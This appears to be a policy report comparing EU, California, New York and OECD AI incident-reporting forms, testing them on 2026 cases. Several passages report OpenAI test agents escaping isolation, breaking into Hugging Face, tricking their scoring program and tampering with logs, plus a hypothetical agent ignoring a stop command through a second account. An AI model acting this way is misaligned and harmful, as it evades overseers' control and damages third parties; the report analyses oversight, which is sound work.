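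The internal-use question has a counterpart in New York but none in the EU or OECD instruments. The omission makes some sense for the Article 73 form, because most high-risk systems are products that a provider has sold to someone else. It is harder to justify for the Code report, because Commitment 9 covers a model's entire lifecycle and the Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. A signatory could therefore have to report an incident that happened entirely inside its own offices, and the AI Office would learn that it was internal only from the report's account of the chain of events. A provider could answer a yes-or-no question in a few seconds, although the EU would need to define internal use more clearly than California and New York have.

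### How closely the Article 73 form follows the OECD criteria

The nine shared fields offer some support for the European Commission's claim that it seeks to align its incident monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible", but the 21 rows leave out many of the OECD's more distinctive criteria. A fairer test is to check, for each of the OECD's 29 criteria, whether the *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* has a field that collects at least part of the same information.

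| OECD group | Criteria | Has a field | Free text | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm details | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| People and planet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Economic context | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Data and input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI model | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Task and output | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other information | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 13 | 8 | 8 |

The form has a field for 13 of the 29 criteria. Nine of those 13 are in the first two groups, and they include the description, date, country, system name and type of harm, which almost any form for reporting a faulty product would have. The OECD's framework is most specific to AI in the four groups on economic context, data, the model and the task. Those groups contain ten criteria, and the form has a field for only one of them, the link to critical infrastructure.

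The Article 73 form also lacks three of the OECD's seven mandatory criteria: title, supporting material and severity. Someone would have to add these to a completed form to make it a complete OECD report.

This alignment is weak, because the Code report shares almost as many of the 21 fields with the OECD framework, or just as many if its template has a place for the provider's name. The overlap probably comes more from what incident reports have in common than from any effort to follow the OECD. The Commission's claim fits the legal definitions better, since the AI Act and the OECD list much the same harms.

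"Wherever possible" is also an overstatement, because the Commission could have followed the OECD much more closely. Nothing in Article 73 prevents the form from including a list of industries or the OECD's tick-box for interactions between AI systems. The Commission was right to leave out some of the OECD's other criteria, such as usage rights and the associated AI Principles, because they would be of little use to a market surveillance authority.

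### Earlier comparisons

When Perset and colleagues designed the OECD framework, they compared four sources and kept every criterion that appeared in at least three. The same test works here if California and New York count as one list, which leaves four lists. Six of the 21 fields appear in at least three of them: the incident dates, the description, the harm type, the people affected, the root cause and the remedial action. Those six would be a sensible starting point for a common form. Perset and colleagues also suggested studying how their criteria align with other reporting mechanisms, such as the G7's framework for developers of advanced AI.

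*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes a set of standard components for mandatory reports, which would also inform voluntary reports and reports from citizens. The brief does not compare the five instruments because it came out in January 2025, before any of them were published.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems as institutions. Three of its seven dimensions have a rough counterpart in the tables: who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, and whether the risk led to actual harm. Comparing fields cannot show the other four, which include the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report. Those four may matter more, because even a good form is of little use if the authority never reads it or if people who know about an incident are afraid to report it.

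Other comparisons cover fewer instruments or go into less detail. Morrison Foerster compares the two state laws and concludes that New York's amendment may make it easier for large developers to comply with both. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the OECD framework with the Commission's on a few points, including causes and affected people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the Code's requirements in a paragraph. Its seven examples of what a report must include leave out the recommendation to the authorities and the data on near misses, two of the fields in which the Code differs most from the state reports.

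## Real incidents of 2026 run through the forms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what its models could do. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through a flaw in a software server on its research network, then searched for the test's answers.

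OpenAI gives the main dates in its technical report of August 2026:

- **8 July:** agents reach the public internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses a break-in.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects that activity with the break-in, tells Hugging Face and starts containment.
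- **21 July:** OpenAI announces the incident.

The agents ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

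About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The article takes its figures from METR, a research institute that investigated the incident. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

### Whether the break-in qualified

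The table counts due dates from 20 July and treats New York's law as if it had already been in force.

| Instrument | Did the break-in qualify? | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 form | No | None |
| Code report | Yes, on the Commission's disputed reading | 25 July |
| California report | No, according to state officials | 4 August, if it had qualified |
| New York report | Probably not | 23 July, if it had qualified |
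| OECD framework | Probably, as an incident | None |

Article 73 did not apply until August 2026. It would not have covered the incident even after that, because a hacking test is not one of the Act's high-risk uses and OpenAI was not selling the agents to anyone.

California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Two of the law's four categories require a death or injury, and Fischer and Presta note that the break-in caused neither. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight can meet the conduct part of the catastrophic risk category, but nothing in the published accounts suggests damage near the category's $1 billion threshold.

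It is less clear whether the remaining category, deception, applies. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored their answers and also tried to tamper with logs. California excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym is designed to test hacking.

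OpenAI could reply that a scoring program is not one of its "controls or monitoring", and that cheating on a test doesn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The first reply would be weak if OpenAI used the logs to watch the agents. The second is stronger, and the state's conclusion is probably right for that reason. If deception did qualify, the 15 days would start when OpenAI discovered it, which may have been well after 20 July.

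New York's definition of a critical safety incident is essentially the same, so the result would be too. The state's reasonable-belief test would make a report due sooner, but a break-in without injuries still wouldn't qualify.

Under the OECD's definition, harm to property doesn't have to be serious. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened on its servers, so "incident" seems a better choice than "hazard". The OECD's tick-box for interactions between AI systems also suits this case well, and none of the other four instruments has one.

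The California result has led to calls to change the law, SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, told Pho that leaving out the OpenAI hack was a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. OpenAI itself wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description, but the proposal, as Engadget quotes it, would require monitoring and doesn't mention reporting.

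### The argument over the EU duty

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. The break-in fits none of the four groups of harm in Article 3(49) well. Hugging Face isn't obviously critical infrastructure, and its code repositories still work after someone copies them. Fischer and Presta doubt that the definition covers the attack and link to the article by Bastians and Herbosch in support. However, that article's summary calls the incident reportable and raises doubts only about future ones.

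The Commission's guidelines on cybersecurity breaches offer a firmer basis for reporting. They may cover only breaches of a provider's own model or infrastructure, but the agents also breached OpenAI's infrastructure. On their way out of its research environment, they took control of a machine and got past network controls. The case for reporting would be weaker if they had attacked only outsiders.

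Another dispute is whether the Act covers tests at all. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a testing environment.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* also reports the reply of Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

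The lawmakers' argument is strongest for the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI describes it as an internal research prototype it never intended to release, so OpenAI may not have been its "provider" in the Act's sense. OpenAI seems to have already released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, since it contrasts Sol with the "pre-release" prototype. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on whether a model was involved, not on whether it was the main cause, so Sol's part in the attack could be enough to trigger them.

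OpenAI also signed the Code, as Soares noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), and its Commitment 9 covers a model's whole lifecycle. OpenAI was probably right to report, but the Code and the guidelines support that conclusion better than the Act does.

### When the Code report was due

Under the Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI's report was due on 25 July if the company became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July. If detecting suspicious activity on 19 July was enough to start the five days, the report was due on 24 July.

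OpenAI may have met both dates. On 31 July, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, that presumably means before its announcement on 21 July. But the officials described the contact as bilateral, expected more information and had not decided whether to follow up formally, so a phone call on 20 July, for example, might not count as the first report under the Code.

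OpenAI's earlier alerts raise a harder question about the deadline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue. On 5 July, after a server failed, they found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

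If the compromise of that server was itself a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code report would have been due on 10 July, the day before agents began compromising Hugging Face's production systems. The AI Office probably could not have done anything in a day, but it would at least have had a reason to ask why the tests had resumed.

OpenAI could defend not reporting by pointing out that the agents later escaped through a different flaw, and that it had contained the first problem within hours of finding it. Its technical report also says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another. That is a weaker defence, because the staff who investigated had already connected the activity with the test, and if only managers' knowledge counted, a company could delay its deadline by not telling them.

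A first report due on 25 July fell eight days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for a lapse that ended before it had that power. It would have a stronger case with later reports, such as the first update, which was due on 22 August if OpenAI filed on 25 July and the incident remained unresolved.

### Filling in the fields from public facts

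The next table uses the same 21 fields as the comparison of blank forms. "Yes" means published accounts contain a usable answer, and "partly" means the answer is incomplete or depends on a judgement.

| Field | What published accounts contain | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | OpenAI, the developer | Yes |
| Recipient | AI Office | Yes |
| Report stage | Nothing | No |
| Other reports | The EU report, but no confirmed filing elsewhere | Partly |
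| Incident dates | 11 to 13 July, or from 8 July | Yes |
| Detection date | 19 July | Yes |
| Place | An American platform; no full list of countries | Partly |
| AI system | Agents in an internal test environment, with no version | Partly |
| AI model | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research prototype | Partly |
| Internal use | Yes, internal testing | Yes |
| Description | A detailed account from OpenAI | Yes |
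| Harm type | Unauthorised access and copied code | Partly |
| Severity | Probably "incident" on the OECD scale | Partly |
| People affected | Hugging Face and four other accounts; no number of people | Partly |
| Near misses | Earlier escapes and the server compromise | Yes |
| Chain of events | A timeline starting in May | Yes |
| Root cause | OpenAI's explanation, with limited outside checking | Partly |
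| Failed safeguards | Network isolation and the response to alerts | Yes |
| Evidence | Reports from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research | Yes |
| Remedial action | Containment, a deactivated prototype and planned controls | Yes |
| Recommendation | Nothing addressed to the AI Office | No |

Public facts fully answer 11 of the 21 fields, partly answer eight and leave two blank. The next table gives the result for each instrument, counting only the fields it has. The row for the Article 73 form is hypothetical, because the form didn't apply.

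| Instrument | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 form | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Code report | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| California report | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| New York report | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| OECD framework | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Someone could fill in nearly all of the California and New York reports from newspaper coverage. The exception is the item on why the event qualifies for reporting, because the event probably doesn't qualify.

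A filer would have to choose which date to report. The California and New York forms take one date, but the intrusion lasted three days, or six if it began when the agents reached the internet. Someone filling in the OECD's "date of first known occurrence" could go back to 13 May, when an agent in a training run used another person's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. OpenAI does not treat that as part of the July break-in, and it says it has no evidence connecting similar activity on 26 May with what Hugging Face disclosed.

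The question about scale would get its oddest answer on the form for high-risk systems, where the "estimated number of users affected" might be zero, if the provider counted only its own customers, or the number of people with Hugging Face accounts. None of the five instruments has a field for the number of agents, 700 in this case, so an official reading the reports might not realise that hundreds of agents had carried out a coordinated attack unless the company mentioned it in the description.

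The evidence field looks stronger than it is. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another research group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They produced 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public depends on OpenAI's own account of the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which matter most for the deadline.

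METR says that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in METR's report. The investigation was voluntary. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules don't require independent investigations, and recommends them for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

None of the five forms has a separate field for when the company told the victim, so two different responses from OpenAI could look the same on all of them. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. When one of its agents breached a portal for Australian Medicare statistics, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised for waiting until it had finished its internal investigation.

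### What the authorities have confirmed

Nobody has published OpenAI's report to the AI Office. The Commission has confirmed that it exists, but its date, stage and answers to the Code's nine items remain confidential. OpenAI's technical report is not a substitute, because OpenAI chose what to include and published it more than a month after the break-in.

There is no public sign that OpenAI filed a report in California. It may not have, since officials consider the break-in below the threshold, though it could have filed a voluntary report through the Cal OES portal out of caution. Incident reports there are confidential, so a journalist could not check, and the public would see at most an anonymised entry in the state's annual summary.

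If New York's law had been in force, its confidentiality rules would have hidden a filing in much the same way, and the public would still have learned about the break-in from Hugging Face and OpenAI.

### DseWiki

In the second case, from 11 May to 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki edited by software developers. They stored results there, sent one another links and answers, and left clues for later agents. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site.

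Four security researchers uncovered this. They counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, a story from the Spanish news agency EFE.

The connection to the EU is clearer than in the Hugging Face case, but the harm is smaller. Wiki edits are normally reversible, and a cluttered site for developers isn't critical infrastructure. An attempt to exploit a flaw is a near miss unless it succeeds. The AI Act therefore probably did not require a report, even on the Commission's broad reading. California and New York would not require one either, because nobody was hurt and the agents' conduct doesn't clearly show a greater risk of catastrophe. In the OECD's terms, the edits may be a minor incident and the attempted exploits a hazard.

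An outsider could fill in several fields here, including the incident's dates, the country and a description. The model's version and the date OpenAI noticed the incident are missing, and without that date nobody outside the company can calculate the reporting deadline.

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the case. On 7 September, while answering questions about DseWiki, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he declined to say when it had arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the use of the German site.

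Both could be right if Regnier meant the Hugging Face report. He doesn't identify the incident in the words Swissinfo quotes, and he withheld the date, which would have helped to identify it. The Commission has clearly confirmed a report from OpenAI, but not that it was about DseWiki.

### RubyGems

The RubyGems case is simpler to file, though its facts are less clear. RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download software written in Ruby. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about exploiting flaws.

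A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

That reading is defensible here. If OpenAI's account is correct, nothing reportable happened. If the researchers are correct, there was an attempted attack, but an attempt alone doesn't fit the AI Act's four groups of harm or the states' definitions. The attempt would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The only usable fields are the month, the target and a disputed description. Someone completing the OECD's severity criterion would first have to decide whom to believe.

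The Code offers the AI Office another way to learn about such events. OpenAI could have mentioned DseWiki and RubyGems in its final report on Hugging Face, since all three involved agents using outside websites in ways OpenAI had not intended. But the Code's item on near misses leaves out models still in training or testing, so OpenAI might have had to include the earlier events elsewhere in the report, and only if it thought they were relevant.

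### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office has had to ask companies for much of the information it wants. Regnier confirmed on 1 September that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to Swissinfo. The New Indian Express instead reports more than 30 requests, not providers, and says they covered copyright as well as cybersecurity and safety, so some had nothing to do with incidents.

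Euronews reported that by 14 October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its Claude models got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Fischer and Presta add that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. It is less clear how formal the investigation is. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as gathering information from AI companies, and the Commission can request information before it opens an investigation.

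According to Uuk, the Commission most recently asked the two companies how many incidents there were, which parts of the EU they affected, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Code's nine items cover only one of the first three questions. A provider describes its response under item 6, but no item covers the number of incidents or the countries affected. OpenAI could therefore have addressed every item without providing two of the facts the AI Office later requested. This gap may not be why the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient. The office does not seem to have published its reasons, and OpenAI may have answered some items poorly.

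In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about themselves. This would take staff, of whom the AI Office has around 125, according to The New Indian Express. Both Benifei and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, consider that too few.

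## What a mapping between the forms would need

A mapping between the forms can only keep information that somebody has already recorded from getting lost or changing its meaning between forms. Even with a mapping, the AI Office would still have had to ask OpenAI about the number and location of incidents, because the Code report has no fields for either.

To convert real reports, a company or an authority would need a crosswalk, rules for adapting the answers to each form, and some fields that the existing forms lack.

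### The parts of a mapping

The core of the mapping would be the six fields that most of the instruments share, from the incident dates to the remedial action. A company would fill these in once and copy them into every report that has room for them. It should also give the event a reference number, such as 2028-014, and write it on every report. Officials in Sacramento and Brussels could then probably confirm that they were dealing with the same event without exchanging the reports.

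Harm types need a conversion table that works in both directions, because a value with only one match in one direction may have several possible matches when converted back. This table covers the Article 73 form and the OECD criteria.

| Article 73 box | OECD harm type | Box to tick when converting back |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Physical | Death or harm to health |
| Harm to health | Physical, psychological or both | Harm to health, or possibly death |
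| Disrupted management or operation of critical infrastructure | Public interest or critical infrastructure | Either infrastructure box, or neither |
| Breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | Human or fundamental rights | The same box, if the duty comes from EU law |
| Harm to property | Economic or property | The same box, unless the loss was purely financial |
| Harm to the environment | Environmental | The same box |
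| No specific box | Reputational | None |

Only the environmental row can be converted back without a further question, and even there the AI Act covers only serious harm.

Severity is harder to map because only the OECD has a scale. The mapping should base severity on the harm, regardless of which authority received the report, because not every legally required report describes a "serious incident". For example, a loss of control that cuts someone's finger is reportable in California but is only an "incident" on the OECD scale. A "serious incident" in OECD data can't be mapped to an Article 73 report until someone has checked that the system is high-risk.

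The mapping also needs a separate field for each date that could matter to a deadline:

- the start and end of the incident
- when a deployer noticed it
- when the company detected it
- when the company learned that its AI was involved, which starts the Code's deadlines
- when it had reason to suspect that the AI caused the harm, which matters under Article 73 after a death and for New York's reasonable-belief test
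- when it decided that the event was reportable
- when it sent each report

Each date should include a time and a time zone. When it is 2 a.m. on 3 March in Lyon, it is 5 p.m. on 2 March in San Francisco, so two accurate reports of a caller's death in Lyon at that moment could give different dates.

Two more fields should link the AI system to the model inside it, with the version and company for each. An entry might read "WardSort 3.1, from company A, built on model 4.2 from company B". If company B later reports a fault in model 4.2, an official could search for every system that used the model.

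For each law, the record should also state which legal trigger the company thinks the event met, and allow "not met", "disputed" and "undecided" as answers. The Hugging Face break-in would be "disputed" under the EU rules and "not met" in California. Without this field, an analyst who found a report in one place and none in the other might conclude that the company had broken the law.

Finally, each converted answer needs a label if the conversion lost information. When a date range becomes a single date, the label could be "shortened, see original". A blank also needs a label giving the reason, such as "not known" or "not asked on the form".

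### One record converted to California's format and back

Suppose in 2028 a developer uses its own frontier model to run a robotic chemistry laboratory. An agent based on the model keeps working after staff tell it to stop, and two technicians suffer serious burns. The developer has signed the Code, so it files a Code report, and someone then writes the California report from it. The last column shows what a person could recover from the California report alone.

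| Item | Code report | California report | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3 to 5 May | 5 May | Partly: the start is missing |
| Harm and victims | Serious chemical burns to two technicians | Same, in the statement | Yes |
| Chain of events | Work starts on 3 May; staff send a stop command on 4 May; the agent continues through a second account; a vessel bursts on 5 May | The agent continued after staff told it to stop | Partly |
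| Model | Version 4.2 | Not included | No |
| Evidence | Logs of 312 actions, and video | Not included | No |
| Response | Second account closed, laboratory shut | Not included | No |
| Recommendation | Warn other laboratories with the same robot controller | Not included | No |
| Root cause | The stop command reached only one of the agent's two accounts | Not included | No |
| Patterns | Two customers' agents ignored stop commands in April, hurting nobody | Not included | No |
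| Why it qualifies | No item | Loss of control causing bodily injury | No item to return to |
| Internal use | No item | Yes | No item to return to |

Even when a developer gives California everything on the state's list, only one of the nine items in the Code report can be recovered in full from the California report. Two can be recovered in part, and six can't be recovered at all.

The conversion also adds information, as the last two rows show. A person could work out the internal-use answer from the chain of events, but the reasons the incident qualifies require a legal judgement that the Code report doesn't contain. Software could draft that item, but someone who knows the statute would have to check it.

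The developer could preserve more by pasting its whole Code report into California's free text, but the result would hardly be "short and plain", and someone would have to separate the items again by hand. It would be better to keep one full record and produce each report from it, so that nobody has to reconstruct a Code report from a California one. The California report would then need only the reference number to link it to the original.

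One full record would also help with corrections. Suppose the developer learns in June that a third technician was hurt. It has to include this in its next update to the AI Office, but amending the California report is optional. If it produces both reports from the same record, software can at least warn the developer that the California report is out of date.

### What needs a change of law

A conversion rule can't make an event reportable under a law that doesn't cover it. If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a company that follows the Commission's guidelines will report the theft to the AI Office but not to Cal OES. A company that wanted to tell Cal OES anyway would struggle to fill in California's second item, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, because the theft doesn't qualify. The California Legislature would have to change the definition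 of a critical safety incident to get these reports.

Different deadlines are easier to handle. Software can calculate them all from the dates in the record, and a company can avoid missing any by sending every report on the earliest due date, but its early reports will contain less. A company that followed New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere would tell the AI Office about most deaths a week before it had to, probably with more blanks and more later corrections. Software can't determine which event starts a deadline when the law is unclear.

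Confidentiality rules are the most serious obstacle for authorities that want to compare reports. The list of permitted recipients in *California SB 53* (2025) includes "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own, so Cal OES probably can't send reports to New York. New York's office has more freedom to share them, so it could send reports to California.

These limits apply to officials. SB 53's reporting section does not prohibit a developer from sending the same facts to several authorities, which is another reason for companies to do the converting. Cal OES could also use shared harm categories in its annual summary, which must already be anonymised and aggregated. This would require no new law or exchange of reports.

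### California's power to accept a federal rule

California's law provides for the possibility that the federal government will introduce its own reporting duty. Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's requirements. The federal text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.

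A developer that wants to use the federal alternative declares this to Cal OES. California then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. A developer that falls short of that standard also violates California's law, so the state can act even if a federal agency does not. Cal OES must withdraw the standard's designation if the federal text stops meeting the conditions.

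This mechanism was designed for AI incidents, but it covers only federal rules, so Cal OES could not use it to accept a Code report or a New York report, however detailed. It also depends on a suitable federal rule, and no federal law yet seems to require frontier developers to report such incidents. An ordinary federal cybersecurity rule would probably fail the purpose test, even if it covered some of the same events.

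If Cal OES designated a federal rule, California could have less information about incidents, because the federal rule need not require developers to report to the state. The annual summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so if every developer used the federal route, the summary could show no incidents even in a year when some occurred.

### The EU's plan for a single entry point

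In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single online entry point where companies could meet several EU reporting duties at once. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of Commission slides explaining the plan to member states, cites a survey in which 82% of organisations said they had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident, and 21% said they had to notify five.

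The Commission estimated that the entry point would save companies about €41.5 million a year, on the cautious assumption that it would halve reporting costs. The calculation covers 160,000 organisations, so each would save about €260 a year on average. This is a small sum, but the Commission also hoped the change would improve the reports.

The entry point would cover five laws:

- NIS2, the cybersecurity directive
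- the GDPR, the EU's data protection law
- DORA, the law on IT risks in finance
- the directive on the resilience of critical entities
- the regulation on electronic identification

The AI Act is not one of them. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* also notes that the plan does not yet include AI incident reporting.

The Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) then set out why France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden rejected the idea of one EU portal. They wrote that companies trust their national response teams, which help victims as well as receive their reports. They also argued that most organisations operate in only one or a few member states, so an EU portal would complicate their reporting for little benefit. The six governments worried, too, that a single store of sensitive reports from 27 countries would be a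 tempting target. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026) records similar objections from several delegations.

In a draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU (2026) replaced the EU portal with a national entry point in each member state. One notification there would reach all the relevant national authorities. ENISA would run only an information site that helps companies find out what they must report and where. The site could not accept reports or store anything that identified a company or an incident.

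The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, the date of its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the national entry points and the information site, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The May draft allowed 30 months before companies had to use the national entry points. If the final law kept that period and came into force in January 2027, companies would have to use them from July 2029.

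The plan would help only with the parts of an AI incident that another law covers. Suppose a hiring tool leaks applicants' health records and also uses them to reject people. The company could report the leak through the national entry point, but it would still send a separate Article 73 form about the discrimination.

Legislators could extend the plan to Article 73 reports by amending the AI Act, because the May draft applies to any EU law that provides for reporting through the entry points. The Code report fits less well because it goes to the AI Office, an EU body, rather than to a national authority.

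A related clause could be more useful to AI companies than a shared portal. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents. The proposal would count such a report as a NIS2 notification if it contained the information NIS2 requires. A similar clause in the AI Act could let one report satisfy both Article 55 and Article 73 when the same company made the model and the system.

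A portal of this kind has operated for the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a manufacturer files once with a national response team, which forwards the notification to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. If the manufacturer chooses the wrong team, it may have to file again. The first version has no API, a connection that would let a company's software submit reports directly, so staff have to type each notification into a web form, even if the company already has a well-organised incident record.

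### The common template in finance

EU financial firms already have a common template for reporting serious IT incidents, but AI companies do not. The template is set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025), which is in force under DORA.

The European Commission's *Annex I Templates for the reporting of major incidents* (2025) gives every field a number. Field 1.1 is the type of submission, field 1.5 is the name of the affected firm, and field 1.6 is its LEI code, an international identifier for companies. Field numbers would make a mapping much easier to write, because a rule could refer to "field 1.5" even if a translation or a later version changed the label. AI reports could also use LEI codes to identify the company behind a model when its name has changed or several subsidiaries have similar names.

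A firm uses the same template for its initial, intermediate and final reports, according to the European Commission's *Article 1 Template for reporting ICT-related major incidents*. For the initial report, it completes only the fields required at that stage. This avoids the choice the AI instruments seem to force between a short form with no field for the cause and a long one that companies can't complete in time. California could ask for its four items within 15 days and the rest of the form later.

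The regulation's recitals, as reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, add that forms should let firms report recurring incidents, correct earlier answers in later reports, and reclassify a major incident as non-major. Of these features, the two EU reports on AI most clearly lack a field for counting recurring incidents.

DORA had already given financial firms a common reporting duty, with the same stages for everyone, when they got a common template. The Commission did not have to reconcile its definition of an incident with California's. The precedent is therefore much more useful for designing a good form than for getting separate legislatures to accept one.

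In its slides on the single entry point, the Commission describes the financial templates as a source of good practice for reports under NIS2, the GDPR and the directive on critical entities, partly because they could reduce the number of fields. It doesn't mention the AI Act in this context, although the Article 73 form was then still a draft and would have been easy to change.

### One form, a published crosswalk or a common core

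*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for a single reporting template aligned with international standards and for an entry point that includes the AI Act. It also proposes that reporting deadlines converge on 72 hours, counted from when the company confirms the incident. Its best argument is that different timelines make companies file premature updates when they should be fixing the problem. A single template would also give authorities comparable data without conversion.

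The proposed form is more attractive than the proposed deadline, which would weaken the AI Act for the most urgent incidents. A company would get three days instead of two to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, and counting from confirmation could delay reports of deaths. In the earlier example of the caller in Lyon, confirmation came 16 days after the first suspicion, so the EU deadline would move from 14 to 23 March, even though 72 hours is shorter than ten days.

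DIGITALEUROPE is writing about EU law, where one legislature could impose a common form. A common form for the EU, California and New York seems unlikely, because either the two states would have to adopt a form designed partly by the EU, or the EU would have to accept a form with four items.

Keeping separate forms and publishing a crosswalk between them would be the quickest option, because no law or form would have to change. The six governments that opposed the EU portal come closest to arguing for this. They want ENISA to map every EU and national reporting duty on a public website that companies can use anonymously. Their map would show who must report what, and to whom, but it would not match individual fields. They see it as a first step, after which governments would align deadlines and templates, harmonise definitions and agree on a common set of data.

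A crosswalk leaves the work to companies and cannot recover information they were never asked for. It also goes out of date. One made in January 2026 would have shown that New York had no field for internal use, which would have been wrong by the end of March. Someone would have to maintain the crosswalk, and no authority has that job for AI incidents. The OECD would be a reasonable choice, since it already has a list of criteria and has no reports of its own to defend.

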